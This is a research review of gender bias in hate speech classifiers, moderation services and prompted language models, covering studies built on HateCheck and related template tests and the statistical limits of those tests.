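- Llama Guard 3 is a language model from Meta, fine-tuned to check whether content is safe. They tested a small and a large version.

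All of these systems gave lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people, and higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims. ToxDect-roberta had the largest shift, scoring sentences about Black people 33.9 percentage points above the median. The large version of Llama Guard was less biased than the small one.

HateBERT's result complicates the explanation based on labels. HateBERT was trained to detect offensive language in general, a broad category like the merged labels, but it still gave sentences about women lower scores than sentences about most other groups. Broad labels may raise the scores of sentences about women relative to those about men, but not above those about other protected groups.

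Jin and colleagues next measured how much hate speech each system missed, using GPT-HateCheck, a set of more varied sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences each system missed, with the average for the other six groups calculated from their results.

| Classifier | Women | Average of other six groups | Group with the most missed |
|---|---|---|---|
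| HateBERT | 41 | 21 | women (41) |
| ToxDect-roberta | 75 | 39 | disabled people (77) |
| Perspective | 38 | 19 | disabled people (45) |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 21 | 12 | disabled people (24) |
| Llama Guard 3, large | 17 | 6 | immigrants (21) |

All five systems missed more abuse of women than of the other groups on average. But only one missed abuse of women more than abuse of any other group, so the problem is not unique to women. The better systems had smaller gaps in percentage points, although the large version of Llama Guard still missed nearly three times as much abuse of women as of the other groups.

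GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote different sentences for each group, so the gaps could come from the content of the sentences as well as from the identity terms. By one automatic measure, the hateful sentences about women were less cold than those about any other group, but among the most dismissive of their targets' competence. Condescension may be harder to detect than open hostility.

A simple correction helps separate the two causes. Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift on HateCheck from its scores on GPT-HateCheck. For women the shift was negative, so this raised the scores. Perspective then missed 22% of the hateful sentences about women instead of 38%, and the gap between women and the other groups fell from 19 percentage points to about 4. Of the sentences about women that it flagged, 95% were hateful, down only slightly from 98%. The identity terms therefore seem to account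 for much of Perspective's gap.

The correction made almost no difference to ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard. Most of their scores are close to 0 or 1, so a small adjustment rarely moves a sentence across the threshold. For these systems, the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the words and how much from the content.

Prompted language models can have the same weakness. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found it in some of the models it tested on HateCheck. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the AUC for detecting hate speech, averaged over eight open models, was lowest for women (0.57) and highest for LGBTQ+ people (0.69).

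### Commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* comes to a more favourable conclusion about women. Its authors sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024, and report that content about women received the most accurate moderation. These are the pinned AUC values for women on three collections of text:

| Service | Civil Comments (online comments) | HateXplain (short explicit posts) | ToxiGen (machine-written, often implicit) |
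|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google text moderation | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Perspective | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The detailed results are less consistent than that conclusion suggests. The average value for women across the five services was the highest of any group on ToxiGen, the second highest on HateXplain (after LGBTQIA+ people), and the third highest on Civil Comments (after Latinx and Asian people). Women had the highest value in only five of the 15 combinations of service and collection. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service had a lower value for women than for any of the seven other groups. That collection included only 202 sentences about women, so small differences there may be due to chance.

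A classifier can have a high pinned AUC and still miss a lot of abuse if its threshold is badly placed. On ToxiGen as a whole, Perspective's ordinary AUC was 0.83, but at the threshold used in the audit it missed 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. The result for women in *Lost in Moderation* therefore doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that Perspective missed 38% of the hateful sentences about women in GPT-HateCheck. The texts also differed between groups, so the hateful posts about women may have been easier to recognise.

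The audit controlled for this in a separate experiment, which swapped identity terms in the templates of Dixon and colleagues and in real posts from HateXplain. It compared each group with a dominant one: women with men, Muslims with Christians, and gay people with straight people. Overall, the services gave slightly higher scores to sentences about women than to the same sentences about men. The difference was much larger for sentences with the word "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts.

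Together with the results of Jin and colleagues, this suggests that classifiers flag sentences about men least readily, sentences about women slightly more readily, and sentences about gay people and some other groups much more readily. This order would explain why a classifier can seem too strict about women when compared with men, and too lenient when compared with other protected groups. The order is tentative because Perspective was the only system tested in both studies, and the studies used different sentences.

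Perspective is available until the end of December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so the current version may not be the one Röttger and colleagues tested in December 2020. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

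The equal accuracy in 2020 and the lower scores for women in 2024 could therefore reflect a change in the model. The same model could also produce both results, if the lower scores rarely moved a text across the threshold, or if they added as many missed cases of abuse as they removed false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can keep studying its behaviour on those texts after the shutdown, but nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to run a new template test on it.

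## Do large language models judge identical sentences about women differently?

Developers increasingly ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is hateful instead of training a classifier. Some of these models make the same errors as BERT-Davidson, even though they were not fine-tuned on tweets whose annotators treated sexist insults as merely offensive. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song tested four prompted language models. Two were clearly more likely to miss a hateful sentence about women than the same sentence about another protected group, a third had a small gap, and the fourth had almost none.

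### One changed word

Wang and Song ran the test on 24 and 25 September 2026. They gave each model the sentences in HateCheck and asked for a label ("hateful" or "non-hateful"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. The prompt did not define hate speech. They compared groups using HateCheck's 421 shared frames, in which only the identity term changes.

All four models did well on the full HateCheck dataset, with balanced accuracy above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences labelled correctly, so random guessing would give 0.5.

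| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful frames labelled differently for different groups | Excess false negative rate for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Frames missed for women but caught for another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 6 |
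| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 2 |

The excess false negative rate compares the false negative rate for women with the average for the other six groups on the same frames. The overall scores do not reveal this gap. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap.

Hy4 also had an excess of 2.9 points for immigrants. No other group had an excess clearly above zero in any model. If there was no frame that Hy4 missed for all seven groups, the published rates imply that it missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, 15 of the 325 about immigrants, and about 3 of the 1,625 about the other five groups.

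Many of the sentences that Hy4 missed were openly hostile. It missed 32 hateful sentences about women in all of HateCheck, including eight that expressed strong dislike, four that used profanity and nine with altered spelling.

Wang and Song argue that the weakness must be structural because it appeared in fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021 and has persisted in models built very differently, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The bias is in the same direction, but BERT-Davidson missed at least 55% of the hateful sentences about women, while Hy4 missed about 9%. One of the four models hardly shows the problem.

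MiniMax's result also doesn't rule out bias. The model missed almost no hateful sentences about any group, which left little room for a gap between groups. It may still rate sentences about women as less hateful than the others, but not by enough to change the label. It also flagged some harmless sentences as hateful, including 27 of the 173 that quote hate speech in order to oppose it.

A platform probably could not close the gap by sending the model's least confident decisions to human moderators to catch the missed sentences. Wang and Song found no systematic difference between groups in how confident the models were when they were wrong.

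### The reasons the models gave

One of the hateful frames is "I really can't stand [identity term] like you." Hy4 labelled the version about trans people hateful, citing "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". It labelled the version about women non-hateful, describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender".

To find out how common this was, Wang and Song used a program to find two kinds of phrase in the reasons. The first kind stated that the sentence targeted a protected group. The second denied this, or described the hostility as personal or aimed at an individual. They counted a frame as a contrast if the reason for the missed sentence about women contained the second kind and the reason for at least one correctly labelled version contained the first.

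| Model | Frames missed for women | Reason denied a group attack or called it personal | Same, for correctly labelled versions about other groups | Frames with a contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Some of this contrast is likely whatever caused the errors, because the obvious reason to give for labelling a hostile sentence non-hateful is that it doesn't attack a group. The sentences about immigrants that Hy4 missed show the same contrast in 9 of 15 frames.

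The search phrases may exaggerate it too. According to the paper's appendix, the program counted "toward a woman" as a sign that the model treated the hostility as personal. The appendix lists no equivalent phrase, such as "toward a Muslim", for the other groups. The paper does not report how many of the 22 contrasts depend on that phrase.

Even an accurate count would not show why the models made the errors. Language models write their output piece by piece, and the prompt listed the label first, then the confidence, then the reason. A model that followed this order had already written the label when it began to explain it, so the reason could be a plausible justification for a choice with another cause, such as a weaker association between the word "women" and hate speech. The models may have reasoned before answering, however, because Wang and Song left the reasoning setting at each provider's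 default. Wang and Song cite earlier research which found that models' explanations often differ from how the models reached their answers.

Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons as a model's stated standard. This is useful in itself because moderators may read them when they review a decision. A moderator who reads that one sentence is group hatred and the matching sentence is a personal grievance gets two different rules.

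Part of the gap may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that people often use "woman" to refer to an individual. All five pairs that Wang and Song print as examples contain "like you", "these" or "that". But this can't explain every error, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which mentions no individual.

Adding sentences about men would help separate the explanations. If a model also labeled "I really can't stand men like you" as personal rather than hateful, the cause would probably be how it processes everyday words for people. If it did this only for the version about women, that would be better evidence that it applies a lower standard of protection to women. Wang and Song could not make this comparison with HateCheck.

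### Does a definition help?

The models might have missed abuse of women because the prompt did not specify that hate speech includes attacks based on sex. To check this, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt and repeated the test on the shared frames.

| Model and group | Excess false negative rate without the definition | With the definition | Change (95% interval) |
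|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| GLM, women | 1.6 | 1.5 | not reported |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The gap for women remained, and neither Hy4's change nor DeepSeek's was statistically significant. The definition may still have had an effect. DeepSeek missed 9 sentences about women instead of 16, and the interval for the change in its gap runs from a slight increase to near elimination.

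Hy4's improvement is smaller than it appears. It missed 27 sentences about women instead of 30, which lowers its miss rate by only 0.9 points. The rest of the change came mainly from Hy4 missing more sentences about immigrants, which raised the average miss rate for the other groups and made the result for women look better by comparison.

Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, so Hy4 arguably followed it more literally than HateCheck's labels do. Wang and Song conclude that models follow a definition in what it leaves out but resist what it includes. This fits Hy4, but they report the effect on immigrants only for that model.

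DeepSeek's justification for one error also relied on the definition. According to this justification, "I really am just going to murder that woman" expressed violent intent towards a woman but did not target her for belonging to a protected group. This reading is reasonable, since the definition requires abuse to be aimed at people because of their group. But DeepSeek labelled the same threat hateful for all six other groups, even though those sentences give no more evidence of motive.

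The wording of the prompt also seems to have little effect on other models. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 potentially harmful sentences with ten prompts. The prompts varied in length, detail and how they defined hate speech. Each model's answers agreed closely across the prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even with agreement that high, the results for one group could still change by a few percentage points.

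### Harmless sentences

The four models showed little sign of flagging harmless sentences about women too often. Their excess false positive rates for women ranged from −1.2 points for GLM to +1.4 for MiniMax, and only GLM's was clearly different from zero. GLM was therefore slightly more lenient towards sentences about women, missing more of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging fewer of the harmless ones. These rates do not compare women with men.

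The larger differences in false positives came mostly from slurs that HateCheck includes only for some groups. For example, 8 of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people came from reclaimed slurs. Many of the false positives for gay people involved reclaimed slurs or words that only look like slurs.

On the shared frames, GLM still had a gap for Black people, an excess of 3.6 points. These frames contain no reclaimed slurs, so the slurs can't explain this part of the gap, although Wang and Song suggest that they do. The remaining gap comes from about five sentences, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so it may be very small.

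### How far does the result extend?

All four models come from Chinese companies, and three are "Flash" versions, a name companies usually give to faster and cheaper models. The test was in English and used a single set of sentences. Larger models from the same companies, or models from elsewhere, might behave differently.

HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so its sentences and labels may have been in the models' training data. Such exposure would be more likely to hide a gap than to create one, because a model that had memorised the labels would get the sentences about women right too. It is a bigger concern for MiniMax's near-perfect detection than for Hy4's errors.

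OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an older American model, showed a similar pattern of errors. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) asked it whether each HateCheck sentence was hateful, without giving it a definition. They report an "error rate" of 47.6% for hate speech against women, compared with 3.2% to 14.2% for the other groups.

That figure is most likely the share of GPT-3.5's missed hateful sentences that were about women. The percentages for the seven groups add up to almost exactly 100, and they fit a total of 63 misses, 30 of them about women. The figure cannot be the share of hateful sentences about women that the model missed. HateCheck has 373 such sentences, so the model would have missed 178 of them, or 7% of all the hateful sentences in the set, but it missed only about 2% in total.

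On that reading, GPT-3.5 missed about 8% of the hateful sentences about women and 1.5% of those about the other groups. The gap is close to Hy4's, but this comparison includes some sentences that exist only for certain groups.

Llama 2, which Kumarage and colleagues also tested, had no such gap. It caught almost every hateful sentence, so, like MiniMax, it missed too few for a difference between groups to appear. But it also wrongly flagged 54% of the harmless sentences.

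Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) got a different result with GPT-3.5 in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, which included a definition of hate speech that listed sex. Their results for each type of sentence imply that the model missed about 7 of the 2,563 hateful sentences in English. Even if all seven were about women, it would have missed less than 2% of the sentences about them. Of the seven groups, the model's overall score was highest on sentences about women, at 91.4 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for Black people. With so few misses, most of that difference must come from false positives.

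The definition may explain the difference, but the two studies also worded the question differently and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Adding text to a prompt can make detection worse as well as better. When Kumarage and colleagues added context to their own short prompt, the share of hateful sentences that the model caught fell from 98% to 85%.

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's dedicated moderation service with a product made by their own company, Contextual AI. Using only its hate categories, OpenAI's service caught all 2,563 hateful sentences in HateCheck, so here too the detection rate could not differ between women and other groups. It wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless sentences.

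The target still affected the service's decisions, even though its perfect detection rate for HateCheck's seven usual groups had shown no difference in missed abuse. Willats and colleagues put three new groups into HateCheck's template sentences: homeless people, Trump voters and furries (people who identify with human-like animal characters). On F1, which combines missed abuse and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, OpenAI's hate categories scored 0.994 for homeless people, 0.894 for Trump voters and 0.873 for furries. Many policies don't protect these groups, so a lower score may be a policy choice.

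### Disagreement between moderation systems

The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems: the four language models they had used to test prompts, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. They used templates to build more than 1.3 million sentences, including 958,500 hateful ones. Each hateful sentence began with "All" or "Some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", sometimes followed by a call for violence.

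On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. Switching moderation systems could therefore change how well a site protects a group, even if its rules stay the same.

Scores varied less for gender than for most other categories. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.223 for gender, 0.311 for groups defined by education and 0.194 for sexual orientation. The gender figure is weak evidence about women in particular, because the nine gender terms appear to include "men", "transgender people" and several slurs as well as "women". Some of the phrases also suit other targets better. For example, "All women need to go back to where they came from" is a strange sentence, so a low score for it would not necessarily be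 a bias.

Still, this design avoids one difficulty with HateCheck, because a sentence that begins "All women are" can't easily be taken as a complaint about one person. If Hy4 missed as many of these sentences as it did in HateCheck, the everyday use of "woman" for an individual would be a less convincing explanation for the misses.

Fasching and Lelkes asked the language models for both a score and a decision on whether to flag each sentence. They also found that the score at which a model switched from passing to flagging varied by group. The two moderation services appeared to use one cut-off for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.629 for Mistral's. A prompted model can therefore give two groups the same scores but different decisions, which AUC and other score-based measures would not detect.

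### Recent American models and guard models

Tests of American models in 2026 provide only indirect evidence of how they judge identical hateful sentences. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models, half of them versions of Google's Gemma 3 and half versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The models' low average AUC for women is hard to interpret, because the figures for Black people (0.58), Muslims (0.59) and white people (0.59) were only slightly higher. The texts also differed between groups, so the low figure for women could be due to the content of the texts rather than the word "women".

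*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested newer American models on moral judgement instead of hate speech detection. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged abuse of a man more acceptable than abuse of a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer in 16 of 50 attempts when asked about abusing a woman, and never refused when asked about abusing a man. These models evidently don't treat harm to women as trivial, but they could still fail to recognise an insult as an attack on women as a group. The study also did not compare women with other protected groups.

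Guard models are language models that screen what people write to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on sentences from web pages, each already flagged by at least one of four simpler filters, and counted how many the guard models labelled unsafe.

| Guard model | Sentences mentioning men | Sentences mentioning women | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
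|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 68.3% |

All three flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. Many of these flags were probably false positives. Two student annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of the sentences the guard models flagged, although the sample was chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed.

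However, the sentences about women differed from those about men. One of the simpler filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 61% of the sentences about women and 47% of those about men. Guard models screen for sexual content as well as hate, so they could flag more sentences about women without reacting to the word "women".

In the table, every guard model's result for women falls between its results for men and transgender people. This order fits the earlier tests, including Jin and colleagues' test of Llama Guard 3, but only a test with matched sentences could show whether the identity terms cause it.

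## Does the result hold when the sentences are reworded?

Rewording the test sentences often changes the size of a measured gap, and sometimes the gap disappears. Its direction is more stable but can also reverse. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and almost none of it concerns hate speech against women. The best-known experiment, in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), covers four tasks, including toxicity detection with templates from Dixon and colleagues.

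### Forty-three rewordings of a toxicity test

Seshadri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 95,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested it on five templates and 43 rewordings. For example, "You are a [adjective] [identity term]" became "I think you are a [adjective] [identity term]". Several specialists in language processing reviewed the rewordings and voted on which to keep.

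In the table, the reworded figures are averages over all the rewordings of a template, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Template | Sentences | Rewordings | FPED, original | FPED, reworded | FNED, original | FNED, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [name] is a [adjective] [identity term] | 72,000 | 10 | 7.52 | 5.65 (1.98) | 1.21 | 2.80 (1.31) |
| Being [identity term] is [adjective] | 1,600 | 8 | 3.71 | 1.66 (1.32) | 1.91 | 3.42 (1.96) |
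| You are a [adjective] [identity term] | 1,600 | 6 | 19.2 | 14.9 (3.65) | 0.24 | 0.56 (0.81) |
| [verb] [identity term] | 400 | 7 | 10.2 | 10.7 (2.54) | 5.60 | 2.19 (2.70) |
| I am/hate [identity term] | 100 | 12 | 1.96 | 1.93 (1.57) | 1.96 | 6.41 (8.84) |
| All | 75,700 | 43 | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

Overall, FPED fell by 25% and FNED rose by 127%. Both are sums over all the identity terms. If the list had about 50 terms, like the original one, the average distance between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 15 percentage points to about 11. For false negatives, the average distance rose from 2 points to 5. The percentage rise in FNED is large partly because FNED was so low to begin with.

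The totals in the last row are averages of the five rows, weighted by the number of sentences. The first template supplies 95% of the sentences because it has an extra slot for a name, so it largely determines the result. Judging by the sentence counts, there are about 45 names, so the program repeated each combination of adjective and identity term about 45 times. If all five templates had equal weight, FPED would fall from 8.5 to 7.0, and FNED would rise from 2.2 to 3.1, an increase of 41% instead of 127%.

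The most striking row, "I am/hate [identity term]", also has the fewest sentences. About 100 sentences would be two for each of the 51 terms, a harmless one with "am" and an abusive one with "hate". With only one abusive sentence per term, each term's false negative rate is either 0 or 1. A classifier that misses the abusive sentence for just one term has an FNED of 1.96, which matches the published figure. Missing ten would raise it to 16. The large standard deviation may therefore mean only that the classifier caught nearly every abusive sentence in some wordings and missed a dozen or so in others, such as the awkward "[identity term] people are who I hate".

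For the first template, the FPED for the original wording is within one standard deviation of the average for the rewordings. The original wording was therefore not unusual, but any single wording gives an imprecise estimate. The choice of template matters even more. A researcher who used only "You are a [adjective] [identity term]" would have reported an FPED about ten times as high as a researcher who used only "I am [identity term]".

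Some rewordings also change the meaning. "Being gay is disgusting" is an insult, but "It feels disgusting to be a gay person" could describe the speaker's own shame. Seshadri and colleagues asked only that a rewording convey something similar, so a classifier may sometimes be right to score the original and the rewording differently.

The sums cover religion, nationality, sexuality and other categories as well as gender, and the paper does not report results for individual terms. FNED could double without any change in the gap for "female", so none of these figures shows how rewording affects the results for women.

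### Rewording tests of gender bias

The study's evidence about gender comes mainly from sentiment analysis, in which a program judges whether a text is positive or negative. Seshadri and colleagues filled seven templates, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", with pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter". In six of the templates, the male versions scored more positive on average, and the difference was statistically significant. The seventh template had no significant difference.

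They then tried 40 rewordings, and 13 gave a different verdict from the original. Nine lost a significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and one showed a significant difference in favour of women instead. That is a lot of disagreement for small changes in wording, but 28 of the 40 rewordings still favoured men and only one favoured women. A slight change in the gap can also change the verdict if it crosses the significance threshold, so the 13 changes in the gap may not all be large.

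The direction of the difference was less stable in another of their tasks, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The doctor in "A doctor bought a bagel" could be a man or a woman, so the correct answer is always "neutral". With sentences like this, the difference between female and male words in the share of neutral answers was −11.4 percentage points, but it was +17.5 points when the sentences were in the passive voice ("A bagel was bought by a doctor").

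Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, added "not" to the verbs in the same test. One model's measured bias fell from 41.64 to 13.40, and it swapped places with another model in the ranking, so a developer using the test to choose the less biased of the two would have chosen differently.

### How many observations are there?

A few wordings can matter a lot, even in a test with thousands of sentences, because sentences from the same frame tend to succeed or fail together.

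Suppose a test has five abusive frames, and a program fills each one with 200 combinations of names and adjectives, all about women. The classifier misses every version of one frame and catches every version of the other four. Its false negative rate is 20%, but the uncertainty depends on what counts as an observation:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent sentences, usual formula | 17.5% to 22.5% |
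| 5 frames, usual formula | −15% to 55% |
| 5 frames, Wilson interval | 4% to 62% |

The first interval is far too narrow. Adding another 200 names would narrow it further without providing any information about a sixth frame. Another author might have written five frames that the classifier always catches, or five of which it misses three.

Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that a cluster counts as a single observation if its results are perfectly correlated, while each sentence counts as a separate observation if the results are unrelated. Real tests fall somewhere in between. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for the clusters.

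With very few frames, even that correction may not work. The second interval in the table includes negative error rates, which are impossible. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that both the usual formula and its version for clusters gave unreliable intervals when there was little data. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, although five frames provide little information whichever formula is used.

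Training is another source of uncertainty. A neural network usually starts with random numbers and sees its training examples in a random order, so each training run produces a slightly different classifier. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several language models ten times each. The models' scores on ordinary test sets barely changed between runs, but on one artificial test of reasoning about numbers, the best and worst runs were 10 percentage points apart. The main cause was again that similar examples changed together.

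Researchers who want to show that training on a certain collection of tweets produces a biased classifier should repeat the training, as Park and colleagues did. If they want to show that Perspective is biased, they only need to test Perspective. Both kinds of study need enough frames. Seshadri and colleagues report variation across wordings but not across training runs.

### When the classifier is close to guessing

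Many of the classifiers that Park and colleagues trained on sexist tweets performed close to chance on the templates, and a gap means something different in a classifier like that.

In an extreme case, a classifier flags 60% of sentences about women and 30% of sentences about men, whether or not they are abusive. Its false positive rates are 60% and 30%, and its false negative rates are 40% and 70%. Both gaps are 30 percentage points. They must be equal because both come from the difference in how often the classifier flags the two groups, so reporting FPED and FNED as separate findings would count that difference twice.

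Park and colleagues' results look much like this, with FPED and FNED within 5 points of each other in all nine classifiers trained on sexist tweets. The gaps are still good evidence that words for women made these classifiers more likely to flag a sentence, but they are poor evidence about the error rates of a classifier that can recognise abuse, because such a classifier would also respond to the rest of the sentence.

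A small gap isn't reassuring either when the classifier performs near chance, as the results of Nascimento and colleagues showed. Other measures can make random guessing look like bias. Selvam and colleagues discuss a test in which a model decides whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about, say, an engineer and a client. The test counts how often the answer changes when the pronoun is swapped. A program that tossed a coin for each answer would change its answer about half the time and look very biased, although gender had no influence on it.

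A classifier can perform near chance because of how the templates are worded. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which score the answers of other language models. On a set of moral comparisons, their accuracy was between 0.417 and 0.585 with the first template, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with one that included a suitable instruction. Similarly, a tweet classifier may misclassify "Being a woman is great" because the sentence is odd rather than because the classifier can't recognize abuse. Researchers should report how well a classifier performs on the templates alongside any gender gap, and try other wordings if performance is near chance.

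### More varied tests

These problems are reasons to write better template tests. Seshadri and colleagues point to HateCheck, which has hundreds of frames and checked labels, as a promising direction. Röttger and colleagues varied the vocabulary and grammar in HateCheck because of the instability Zhou and colleagues had found. When the same frames are used for every group, a wording that is equally hard for all of them creates no gap.

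*Same Sentence, Different Construct* found in 2026 that the 32 hateful sentences about women that Hy4 missed came from 13 of HateCheck's 18 types of hateful sentence. This variety makes the results more convincing, because one strange phrase can't explain the gap. The study also resampled whole frames to compute its confidence intervals. But all the frames come from HateCheck, and the study did not reword them.

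*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) describes the closest thing to a reworded HateCheck in English, a set of sentences written by GPT-3.5. HateBERT's average score for hateful sentences was 0.91 on HateCheck and 0.77 on the new set. For harmless sentences, it was 0.63 on HateCheck and 0.36 on the new set. HateCheck's wording therefore made HateBERT look better at detecting abuse, but worse at recognizing harmless sentences, than the more natural sentences did. HateBERT missed, for example, the hateful sentence "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure."

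Jin, Wanner and Koya later compared error rates for women with those for other groups, which the paper had not done. The difference was in the same direction on the new sentences as they had found on HateCheck. This is the best available evidence that the result for women holds when the sentences are reworded, although GPT-3.5 wrote different content for each group.

Labels are also less reliable when a language model writes the sentences. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck's templates for four South-East Asian languages and used a language model to write further examples. Native speakers approved 83% of the template sentences they checked but only 72% of the model's. The model's sentences had to meet extra conditions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a researcher who uses a language model to reword a test needs people to check the new labels.

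No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the toxicity experiment, or to have reworded HateCheck's frames and compared women with other groups. Recent work on other kinds of bias gives mixed results:

- *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how differently language models represent demographic groups internally. Paraphrasing the templates roughly halved the differences, but the groups remained easy to tell apart.
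- In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs* (2025), one type of template revealed gender bias in how BERT assigned character traits, while another type revealed none.
- *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded a test of bias about places in four ways. The bias was no weaker with the original wording, but on questions about intelligence, one change raised the share that GPT-6 Luna refused to answer from 10% to 61%.

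*Lost in Translation* (2026) measures how much a bias score changes when only the wording does, and treats that as a noise floor, the amount of change to expect without any real difference in bias. Someone could do the same with HateCheck by rewording each frame several times without changing the group. Hy4 gave different labels to different groups in 10.5% of the hateful frames. If it changed its label almost as often when only the wording changed, the 10.5% figure would be weak evidence of bias. But random changes alone would not explain why the version Hy4 missed was so often the one about women.

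## Do template results carry over to real posts?

Even reworded templates are artificial sentences, so researchers also need real posts to learn how a classifier treats women in practice. Real posts are seldom labeled with the gender of the people they discuss, so researchers have either searched them for gendered words or paid people to read them. Tests on older tweet collections mostly found a gap in the same direction as the template tests, but the gap between women and men was close to zero on a large set of news comments.

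### Searching for gendered words

Sobhani and Delany describe two ways to find texts about women and men. The simpler one, identity term sampling, counts the words in a text that appear on a list of male and female terms, such as "father", "waitress" and "she". It labels the text with the gender that has more words, or with no gender if there is a tie.

The other method, identity term pattern extraction, splits the text into sentences and checks each one for nine grammatical patterns in a fixed order. The first is a gendered subject ("my mother"), and later ones include "his name", "female character" and "tell him". The first pattern that contains a gendered word determines the sentence's gender label, and the majority of sentences determines the text's. The two methods can label the same text differently. "My sister thanked the man and his brother" has one female word and three male ones,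 so sampling would label it male, but pattern extraction would label it female because of its subject.

Sobhani and Delany checked both methods on 63,454 online comments from Jigsaw that people had already labelled as mentioning women or men.

| Method | Comments given a gender | Correct overall | Correct when the method chose "female" | Correct when it chose "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term sampling | 77.1% | 89.0% | 96.9% | 81.2% |
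| Pattern extraction | 83.9% | 81.8% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

More than a quarter of the comments that pattern extraction classified as male were about women, according to the human labels. This may be partly because the word list counts "god", "lord" and "hero" as male, so a comment like "God help her" could end up in the wrong group.

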